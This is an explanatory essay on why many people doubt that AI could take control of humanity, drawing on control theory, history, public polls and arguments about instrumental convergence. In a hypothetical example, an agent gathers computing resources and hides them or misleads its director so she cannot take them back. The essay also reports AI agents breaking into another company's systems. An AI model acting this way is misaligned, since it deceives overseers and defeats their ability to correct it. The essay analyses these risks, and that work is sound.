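# Why people find it hard to believe that AI could take control of humanity, even as they rely more on computers

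## What does it mean for AI to take control, and how does that differ from depending on computers?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive power over humanity against people's will. In most accounts, it happens suddenly. Academics, AI companies and governments now discuss the possibility at length, but many other people think it absurd, including some who know the technology well. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Bales, quotes Yann LeCun calling the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both take the threat seriously.

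People trust computers to clear card payments, fly airliners for most of a journey and hold the records hospitals use to treat patients. Yet many of them find it very hard to imagine machines in charge. To judge whether they are being inconsistent, we have to distinguish several things that ordinary speech runs together. One is salience, meaning how much an issue occupies people's minds and affects their choices. A person can believe that a danger is real but rarely think about it, which to others looks much like disbelief.

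### Relying, depending and being in control

Relying on a system means using it and acting on what it produces. A driver relies on satellite navigation when she follows its directions. She can do that every day without needing it, if she knows the roads. She becomes dependent when going without it would cause her unacceptable difficulty, perhaps because she moved to the city last year, never learned the streets and keeps no map in the car.

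Someone who relies on a navigation app may still be in control. She chose the destination, she can see the barrier if the route leads to a closed bridge, and she can change her destination halfway. People lose control when they can no longer steer or correct outcomes that matter to them. She loses it if the signal drops at night in a district she doesn't know or, less obviously, if the map is wrong and she has no way of noticing.

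A nurse relies on a hospital's record system when he gives the dose shown on the screen. The hospital depends on the system once the paper charts are gone and the staff who could run a ward on paper have retired. Two processes deepen this dependence. In automation complacency, people check an automated system too little because it usually works, as when the nurse stops comparing the dose with the patient's weight. In deskilling, people lose an ability because a machine now does the task, so that in time nobody on the ward can work out the dose by hand.

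Even then, the hospital can keep control as long as a pharmacist can correct a false allergy entry and the managers can switch suppliers. It loses control when errors spread through the records faster than anyone can find them, or when doctors see that the software ranks patients badly but nobody can change the ranking.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that fits both cases: control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the result is not a foregone conclusion. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and winning the lottery isn't control, because nobody can do it reliably. The paper adds that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. A junior doctor who cannot override an on-screen warning has lost control of that prescription, but the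 managers who chose the warning have not lost any control.

On these definitions, people who trust computers but dismiss the idea that AI could take control are not contradicting themselves. People depend on electricity more completely than on any computer, because computers need it too, but electricity does not rule them. A long blackout would be a loss of control, because pumps, tills and heating would stop and people could not get what they wanted. But the grid has no goal that the blackout serves, and when engineers restore the power, people get back what they lost. Depending on something therefore does not mean being governed by it. Someone who thinks of computers as a kind of electricity can rely on them heavily without fearing them much.

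Dependence on electricity gives leverage to anyone who can cut the supply, such as a hostile government. Electricity can't use that leverage itself because it isn't an agent, a system that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal. Software that stores a patient's chart is a tool that only responds to its user, while software that decides whom to admit, books the bed and reschedules the operations is partway to being an agent. People who depend on the grid also still make their own decisions, whereas AI systems take over some of them.

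### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

The usual argument for a takeover starts with agents, which developers build because it is useful to give a machine a goal and let it find the steps. Some of these agents might turn out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. The argument also relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable agents with very different goals will share subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. For example, money would help both an agent that trades shares and one that looks for new drugs. If such agents became numerous and more capable than people, and already ran much of the economy and the armed forces, they might succeed in taking more power than anyone meant to give them.

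In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explicitly contrasts this with abrupt scenarios. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, draws a related distinction, which it attributes to Bengio, between active loss of control, where an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, and passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The two distinctions overlap, but passive loss can also be sudden, as when an office stops checking its software in a single afternoon, and an AI system could actively erode its overseers' power over twenty years.

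Bales asks what people would lose in an AI takeover. He distinguishes between power over someone, which is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not, and power to do things, which is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. From these two senses of power, he derives three forms of human disempowerment.

Domination, in which AI systems would hold illegitimate power over people, is the form closest to the films. The power has to be illegitimate because power over others does not always disempower them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides who trains and who plays, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Domination in the weak sense requires only that the systems could force people to obey, even if they never did. Bales thinks this would plausibly follow from a takeover, and he focuses on whether AI systems would use the ability.

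He uses "incapacitation" to mean that AI undermines people's capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friendships and some purpose. A system that took most of the land and energy for its own projects would incapacitate people without commanding them to do anything.

Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole would lose its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could still live comfortably. In one of Bales's cases, they keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no say. He concedes that some would not call this disempowerment. Most people who scoff at robot overlords have something very different in mind, so they can confidently reject domination without ever having considered disenfranchisement.

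Bales also finds a gap in the simplest argument for worry, which is that power is a contest and AI will gain it, so humans will lose it. This reasoning holds for illegitimate power over others, because one party can dominate only if another is dominated, but it doesn't hold for power to do things. For example, when a researcher cures a cancer, both the researcher and the patients gain wealth and options. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power to do things, so further premises are needed to conclude that AI will disempower humans.

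Some of those premises are hard to satisfy. An AI system would have a reason to control people if it wanted their labour or feared their interference. It would then have to be in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need or fear them. Force would also have to serve it better than trade. A system outside this zone might still take the resources people live on, even if people were useless and harmless to it, if its goals were vast in scale and could never be satisfied. Whether AI systems will have such goals is an empirical question, and Bales considers the existing arguments speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, but he argues only that the matter is unsettled.

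### Losing control when nothing gains it

AI could therefore gain power without people losing any. Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without AI gaining it.

They begin with a complaint about the existing literature, much of which treats loss of control as a failure to constrain the AI. They would rather ask whether people can still do what they want to do. A farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook, they observe, stays hungry. On their account a person, a company or a whole society needs four things to be in control:

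- the ability to set goals, and to change them later
- a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety, a term from the theory of control systems
- parts whose own goals fit sufficiently well with the goals of the whole

A serious failure in any of these can make people lose control, even if control doesn't pass to somebody else. Chin and colleagues' clearest example is a court swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. The judges still want to find out what happened, and no machine has a say in the verdict, but the court can no longer do its job reliably because it has too much to sift. Research journals face the same problem with fake submissions. They also point to AI agents that inadvertently shut down parts of Amazon's cloud service while working on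 its code. These agents could disrupt other people's communications without any ambition to rule.

This argument is logically hard to fault, and the blackout already makes the same point without any AI. But the definition is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time and comes in degrees, and someone who denies that AI could ever rule humanity can still accept that it could clog a court. The interesting cases are those where the loss is grave and nobody can reverse it. Earlier work by Stix and colleagues, which Chin and colleagues discuss, proposes sorting such cases by severity and persistence. The argument does undercut the common assumption that people will stay in charge if the computers around them want nothing and could never take charge.

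A broader objection is that people never controlled their societies, so they have no control to lose. Chin and colleagues discuss two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who describe control over complex systems as a collapsing "fantasy" and recommend observing such systems and shaping the conditions around them. But observing and shaping in this way is very nearly control, if control doesn't have to mean giving orders. A government that cannot command an economy can still steer it toward some results and away from others, and it would notice if it lost that ability.

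### Earlier versions of the fear

People worried about machines taking control before electronic computers existed, though most early writers on the subject did not imagine a revolt. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving far faster than animals because people did the selecting. He expected machines to become supreme and to treat humans well, much as humans treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He also observed that more people every day were spending their lives tending machines.

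Butler feared that machines would domesticate people, kindly, as each came to depend on the other. He wanted every machine destroyed at once, and said that if people thought this impossible, that proved their servitude had already begun. Electricity is a good counterexample, because people could not give it up without disaster, yet they are not its servants. It is also unclear how seriously Butler meant any of this. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery, he recalls writing a second newspaper article that treated machines "from a different point of view". The novel also includes that view, which is that machines are extra limbs, part of the human body rather than its rivals.

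*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is a story about dependence. Nearly everyone lives alone in an underground cell, and a worldwide Machine supplies every need. A young man named Kuno tells his mother that people built the Machine to do their will but can no longer make it do so, and that it develops "not on our lines". The story includes plenty of coercion, but it is a human committee that threatens people with exile, and the device that drags Kuno back from the surface is repair equipment closing a hole. Later the authorities abolish the respirators people need to go outside, which removes the last alternative to life inside the Machine. Almost nobody objects, because advanced thinkers had long considered such trips foolish. The inhabitants eventually die because the Machine breaks down.

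Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, came closer to the idea of a takeover. He spoke on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, as part of a series that *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs from transcripts. Another speaker had repeated Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century maxim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Turing agreed that a machine does what we order, but denied that we must therefore know what the consequences will be. Even if people kept thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, the species should feel greatly humbled. In another talk from about the same time, he said that one would have to expect the machines "to take control" at some stage because they would outstrip human intelligence, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.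 He dwelt more on humiliation than on terror, and scholars still argue over how much of what he said was teasing.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener worried that people could lose control of a machine even if it obeyed them. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and in 1948, as Chin and colleagues recount, he described control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system toward a goal. But people are slow to give feedback. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that a fast machine might carry out the purpose people had given it before they could see that it was the wrong purpose and step in.

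## How many people actually doubt it?

Butler, Turing and Wiener were unusual in their time, but by 2026 most Americans reported a similar worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. If that figure can be taken at face value, few people find the danger hard to believe.

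But other polls from the same year put the share of believers at 45% or 27%. The pollsters asked different questions. Some asked how concerned people were, others how likely they thought the outcome was, and others which issues mattered most to them. People also picture different things when they answer. Someone who fears a terrorist armed with AI may still think it absurd that AI could take control by itself.

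Most of these polls also ask about extinction, or about threats to humanity in general. Neither a takeover nor gradual disempowerment has to kill anybody, so answers about extinction are only indirect evidence of what people think about control.

### Why concern is not the same as belief

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned, if at all, they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, 46% in all.

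This question is a poor measure of belief because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction at one in two hundred and is very concerned, because everyone she loves would die. Her neighbour puts it at one in three, but he is ninety and has stopped worrying about the future. YouGov would count her as concerned and him as unconcerned, although he thinks extinction is much more likely than she does. Some people may also say "very concerned" just to show that they think human extinction would be terrible.

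YouGov ran a second poll that month, asking 1,000 adult citizens how likely each of nine possible causes of extinction was and, separately, how concerned they were about it. Likelihood and concern sometimes differed. 62% of people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the figures were close, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely and 46% at least somewhat concerned. Only 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race, which is the closest measure in these polls of how many people can't believe it at all. The others, a little under half, thought it unlikely or weren't sure.

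Naming a danger seems to make people more worried about it. Early in the second poll, before it mentioned any cause, 43% were concerned about the human race ending. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who worries about nuclear extinction is worrying about extinction. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than the general case that includes it. A quarter of respondents were also concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. So part of the 46% probably comes from people who say they are concerned about almost any danger suggested to them.

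In the larger poll, the questions just before this one raised the possibility of AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that these questions had frightened people into their answers, but YouGov left them out of the second poll and got 46% again.

### Three years of the same question

Concern then fell and recovered. YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% at the end of June, when it surveyed 1,112 adult citizens. YouGov's *AI* (2026) found 45% in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. These smaller polls have margins of error of about four points, so the dip was probably real, but the difference between 43% and 45% is too small to show a change. After three years the public as a whole was about as worried as it had been at the start.

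Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults. Hearing more about AI doesn't seem, by itself, to make people more afraid that it will end humanity.

But concern varies with political views. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) found that concern had risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans.

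Democrats and Republicans have also swapped positions on trusting AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, as Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports. The swap took less than two years and probably didn't come from studying what the technology can do, so some of the belief and some of the doubt in these polls must be fairly shallow.

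### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about the subject again in September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had since called for slower development.

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The political gap was fairly small, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's in that group. The question is about the size of a risk, so it comes closer than YouGov's to measuring how likely people think the outcome is.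 The top answer is hard to take literally, though, because if one adult in six were nearly certain that humanity was doomed, we would expect to see signs of it outside opinion polls.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it.

In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This second question doesn't measure fear or belief, though people often cite answers like these as evidence of fear. Someone can think human control is extremely important without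 expecting AI to take over, just as a driver can think working brakes are extremely important without expecting a crash.

Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher than the 45% that YouGov had found six months earlier. The events of the summer may have frightened people, but concern was already about as high in Britain seven months before the break-in. In YouGov surveys of about 1,200 UK adults each in early December 2025, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

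| Poll | Concern that AI... | Concerned | Not concerned | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, spring 2026 | will cause the end of the human race | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| YouGov, UK, December 2025 | could eventually pose a threat to humanity | 75% | 20% | 5% |

The two high figures come from questions about what AI *could* threaten, and the low one from a question about what it *will* end. Worrying about a possible threat takes much less conviction than predicting an end. The low figure also comes from the poll in which 18% were unsure, and some of those people might have said they were somewhat concerned if they had had to choose. The polls aren't directly comparable, because they differ in country (Britain or America) and date. Still, a pollster could apparently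 get a figure in the seventies just by asking about a vaguer danger, without any alarming news.

In each of these versions, between a fifth and two-fifths of adults say they are not concerned. Those who say they are "not at all" concerned make up 16% in YouGov's American survey and 11% in Quinnipiac's.

### Fear of AI or fear of people

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

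Even if the 33% who chose autonomous agents were all among the 73% concerned about human survival, that would leave 40% who were concerned but didn't choose agents. So at least 40% of American adults are concerned that AI could threaten human survival but don't say that autonomous agents worry them more than human misuse. Many of them may be imagining a government, a criminal or a company with a powerful tool. Someone imagining this can be very frightened of AI and still find it hard to believe that AI would take control.

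It would be wrong to count them all as doubters, because Quinnipiac made people choose. Somebody slightly more afraid of dictators than of rogue software had to give the same answer as somebody who thinks rogue software is a fantasy. The CBS finding suggests that many people worry about both. Fear of misuse also isn't a comforting alternative to fear of losing control, because most people would lose control if a small group used AI to dominate everyone else.

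### What people expect AI to be able to do

YouGov's spring 2026 survey may help explain why people doubt a takeover while worrying about AI in general. Respondents compared AI with professionals at fifteen tasks chosen at random from a longer list, both at the time and as they expected it to be in ten years. Adding up the answers in YouGov's tables gives the share who thought AI was at least equal to the professionals.

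For creating software, 54% thought AI was already at least as good as professionals, and 55% thought it would be in ten years. The share rose from 29% to 33% for running a business, from 20% to 26% for judging court cases, and from 30% to 42% for driving, one of the larger changes. Americans expected a decade of development to make little difference, although AI was improving from month to month. They were also most sceptical about the kind of work that governing involves, with 52% expecting AI to still be worse than professionals at judging court cases in ten years, and 56% expecting the same for complex ethical decisions.

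People who expect AI to be a poor manager in 2036 have a sensible reason to doubt that it could take over a country, though their doubt is only as reliable as their forecast. Oddly, 54% of the same sample said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. They may have been thinking of a more distant future, or they may not think intelligence is what makes someone good at running a business.

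People seem to find it much easier to believe that they could gradually lose their say. In the same survey, 80% were concerned that AI would lead to less human oversight in decision-making, including 57% who were very concerned, and 77% were concerned about people becoming more dependent on technology, but only 45% were concerned about extinction. Extinction is obviously worse than a decline in oversight, so if concern reflects both how bad something is and how likely it is, more people must be concerned about oversight because its decline seems likelier. Some people probably think it has already started. "Oversight" is a vague word, and a person annoyed by an automated insurance decision could give the same answer as one who fears the end of democracy. But the answers are more consistent with a public that finds gradual disempowerment plausible than with one that feels safely in charge.

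People who use AI don't seem especially inclined to dismiss the danger either. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain much of this gap, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In a 2026 YouGov survey that asked whether any technology might end the human race, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, compared with 41% of the public. These polls don't measure people's broader dependence on computers for wages, medicine and electricity.

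### What AI researchers thought

The best-known survey of specialists, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), is now dated. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, meaning that half of those who answered gave that figure or less. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

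This question is better than the ones pollsters put to the public, because respondents give a number and it covers disempowerment. It also shows how misleading the word "doubt" can be. A researcher who answered 5% thinks the disaster probably won't happen, so a poll that asked whether it was likely would count them as a doubter. The same researcher might well be very concerned, since engineers would close a bridge that had a 5% chance of collapsing. A poll like YouGov's would then count them as a believer.

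Wording affected specialists' answers too. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human failure to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the 5% for the broader question, even though the broader question includes every such case. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result closely resembles the public's answers about nuclear weapons and extinction. The difference between 5% and 10% doesn't support strong conclusions.

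The survey also predates the AI agents of 2026. Some researchers have become publicly alarmed since then. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) mentions Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. One estimate can't show how researchers' views have changed overall, particularly since newspapers are more likely to report on alarmed researchers than calm ones.

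### Believing it and ranking it low

In the magazine The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but six per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Exactly a quarter of all voters believed that extinction was likely but left AI off their list of top issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and listed AI, so most of the 6% who listed AI were presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

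Nearly three-quarters of voters did not say that extinction was likely, so most were doubters in a weak sense. This is better evidence that people find the danger hard to believe than any of their answers about concern, though the group includes people who didn't know and people who, like the typical AI researcher in 2023, thought the danger real but improbable. The other quarter did not find it hard to believe. They said extinction was likely, but this belief had little effect on what they wanted from politics.

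The magazine's headline says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far. With only two issues to list, someone who can't pay the rent may leave out extinction without being indifferent to it. Others may think that no politician could do anything about AI. Many may also have held the belief only weakly and answered a stranger's question after a few seconds' thought. The poll cannot separate these explanations.

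In Britain, too, few people thought first of this danger in 2023, even in the week when the government hosted an international summit on AI safety. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI was of risks to humanity's survival, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society.

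People can have an AI takeover in mind and still worry more about their jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator* in an Associated Press interview reported by Fortune, and said he didn't know where AI was "going to land". His main concern, understandably, was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

By contrast, people support AI safety policies when a pollster offers them. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", against 31% who wanted it to continue. Respondents can agree to a safety measure without giving anything up, whereas putting AI among their top two issues means leaving out another issue. The low ranking is therefore better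 evidence of how important people consider AI than the high support is.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and opinion could then shift quickly. The same poll gives this some support. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which the magazine describes as the two most exposed to AI so far. Jain also compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. This is only one analogy from American electoral politics, and Jain says nobody knows the political implications yet.

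The Argument finished its interviews about a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so AI may have risen in voters' priorities since. In a survey of 1,277 adults that Reuters and the pollster Ipsos finished on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for slower development. But the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39%, a change no larger than the poll's margin of error.

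## Why does a computer seem neither willing nor able to seize power?

Many people who fear what a dictator or a criminal might do with AI still find it absurd that AI could take over by itself. They can argue that a computer doesn't want anything, so it has no motive to rule. They can also argue that it is just software on a server, with no hands and no soldiers, so it couldn't rule even if it wanted to. Either reason, if sound, would be enough to dismiss a takeover, which would need both a motive and the means. Neither is an argument against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any AI to seize power.

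### What kind of mind people see in a machine

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) asked visitors to a website to compare the minds of thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Most of the surveys covered a single mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, and went through all 78 pairs of characters. A respondent might judge, for example, whether a five-year-old girl was more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

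Across 2,399 completed surveys, the ratings of eighteen capacities varied along two dimensions. One, which the researchers called "experience", covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, rage and desire. The other, "agency", covered seven, including planning, memory, self-control and communication. A character could score high on one and low on the other. According to Theriault and Young (2014), people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear.

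This fits the first intuition well. Planning is part of agency and desire is part of experience, so someone who sees machines this way will readily believe that a computer can work out how to do something, but not that it wants to. Yet respondents also saw God as having much agency and little experience, and few people think God is too unfeeling to rule. So a lack of feelings can't be the whole reason computers seem harmless.

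The two dimensions are probably real features of how people think, since several independent research programmes have found similar ones, according to the review *Causes and consequences of mind perception*. But the 2007 respondents were volunteers, aged 30 on average, who judged a robot from before the era of chatbots, and nobody asked them about a takeover.

If people doubt that AI could take control because they see no mind in it, describing AI in human terms might weaken that doubt. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half of these packets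 used human-like language and half avoided it. In the human-like version, participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, including whether people might become unable to turn advanced systems off.

The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike ordinary significance tests, Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When Hou and colleagues pooled the two technologies, they found evidence that human-like language made little or no difference to views about losing control. The result for language models alone was inconclusive, which is unfortunate because a chatbot is much easier to imagine seeking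 power than a system that recommends films.

Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but it was again unclear whether they had changed their minds about losing control. Beliefs about control may be harder to shift than general attitudes, or the group may have been too small to show a change. Hou and colleagues also point out that a single session can't measure the effect of years of exposure. Most participants had presumably been hearing that computers "think" and "decide" since long before the study.

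### The argument from evolution

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues that intelligence does not by itself supply a motive to seize power. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, and points out that the goal has to come from somewhere else, so being smart "is not the same as wanting something". He attributes some humans' desire to dominate others to natural selection. Pinker thinks that people who imagine robots deposing their masters are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general.

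LeCun, whom Bales quotes ridiculing the idea, makes a similar case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argue that animals have a survival instinct because it helped their ancestors to survive and breed, whereas AI systems have no such ancestry and so no such instinct unless somebody gives them one. They add that the urge to dominate seems to go with testosterone more than with intelligence. Among Asian elephants, which are also clever animals, females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, whereas males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The evolutionary biologist Pagel (2015) likewise writes in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* that computers "don’t mind, much less worry, about being switched off".

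Intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to rule, as elephants show. But the best-known stories about dangerous AI don't depend on such a wish. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine designed to make paperclips turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including people, without any interest in ruling them. The science writer Michael Shermer, who retells the story in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, objects that a computer that "wants" to make paperclips would have to have emotions. That seems wrong, since a navigation app can find a new route after a missed turn without feeling anything.

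### How an agent could gain from power without wanting it

The usual reply to Pinker is instrumental convergence, the thesis about shared subgoals. An example shows how it works.

Suppose a museum owns millions of old letters and gives an AI agent one goal, to transcribe as many as possible in 100 days. On one rented computer, the agent can transcribe 1,000 letters a day, or 100,000 in total. If it first spent ten days doing paid typing and used the money to rent nine more computers, it would transcribe 10,000 letters a day for the remaining ninety days, or 900,000 in total. Gathering resources first is nine times better by the agent's only measure, the number of letters transcribed, even though the agent doesn't value money or computers for their own sake.

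The same comparison gives the agent a reason to keep what it has gained. Suppose the museum's director finds out about the typing business and decides to take away the nine extra computers at the end of day 50. The agent would then finish with 450,000 letters, half as many as before. A plan that stopped her, perhaps by hiding the computers or misleading her about them, would score higher than a plan that let her go ahead. The reason is the 450,000 lost letters, not any grudge against the director or fear of her. Her wishes don't affect the score unless somebody has made them part of the goal.

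Only a goal with a broad scope gives an agent reason to gather resources on a large scale and for a long time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, survival would help a coffee-fetching agent only until the coffee arrived. Similarly, if the museum had wanted a single letter, renting more computers would have been a waste of time.

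*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proves that in certain environments more goals favour moving towards states with more options than towards states with fewer. Imagine a corridor that forks, with one room on the left and three on the right. If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four rooms, turning right is the best choice three times out of four, so we can predict that it will probably turn right without knowing which room it prefers. Being switched off resembles the room on the left, because it leaves the agent with no further choices. But the theorem assumes that goals are picked at random and that agents always choose the best action, and neither is true of the systems developers build.

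Pinker's critics are a little unfair when they accuse him, as they often do, of overlooking instrumental convergence. Several readers of the online post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complain that he seems never to have come across it, but in 2015 he considered an AI that commandeers energy for one goal and tramples on human safety. He answered that engineers would build in precautions, as the makers of table saws did, and would have plenty of time because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". That answer relies on a mistaken forecast of slow progress rather than on evolution.

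### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad has a better objection. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- power would help agents with many different goals
- many agents would actually pursue power
- many agents would pursue it so far that humanity was permanently and catastrophically disempowered

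The museum example supports the first claim, but a takeover requires the third to be true. Thorstad would find a large sum of money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The museum's agent cheats the director only because the example gives it a single goal. If the agent also gave enough weight to her wishes, it would return the computers and transcribe fewer letters.

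To seize power, an AI agent would have to be badly misaligned, not just slightly. Thorstad imagines a system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but wouldn't cause people to lose control of civilisation. A dangerous system would have to care very little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that disempowering them seemed worth it. Thorstad doesn't think anyone has given good reason to expect developers to build and deploy such systems. The known examples of AI learning the wrong goal often involve very simple programs, such as one that researchers trained to open chests with keys but that learned to collect keys instead.

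Modern language models understand instructions much better than that. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected it for the correct moral reasons. This is evidence that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described one, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent will do when causing harm is the easiest way to finish a task.

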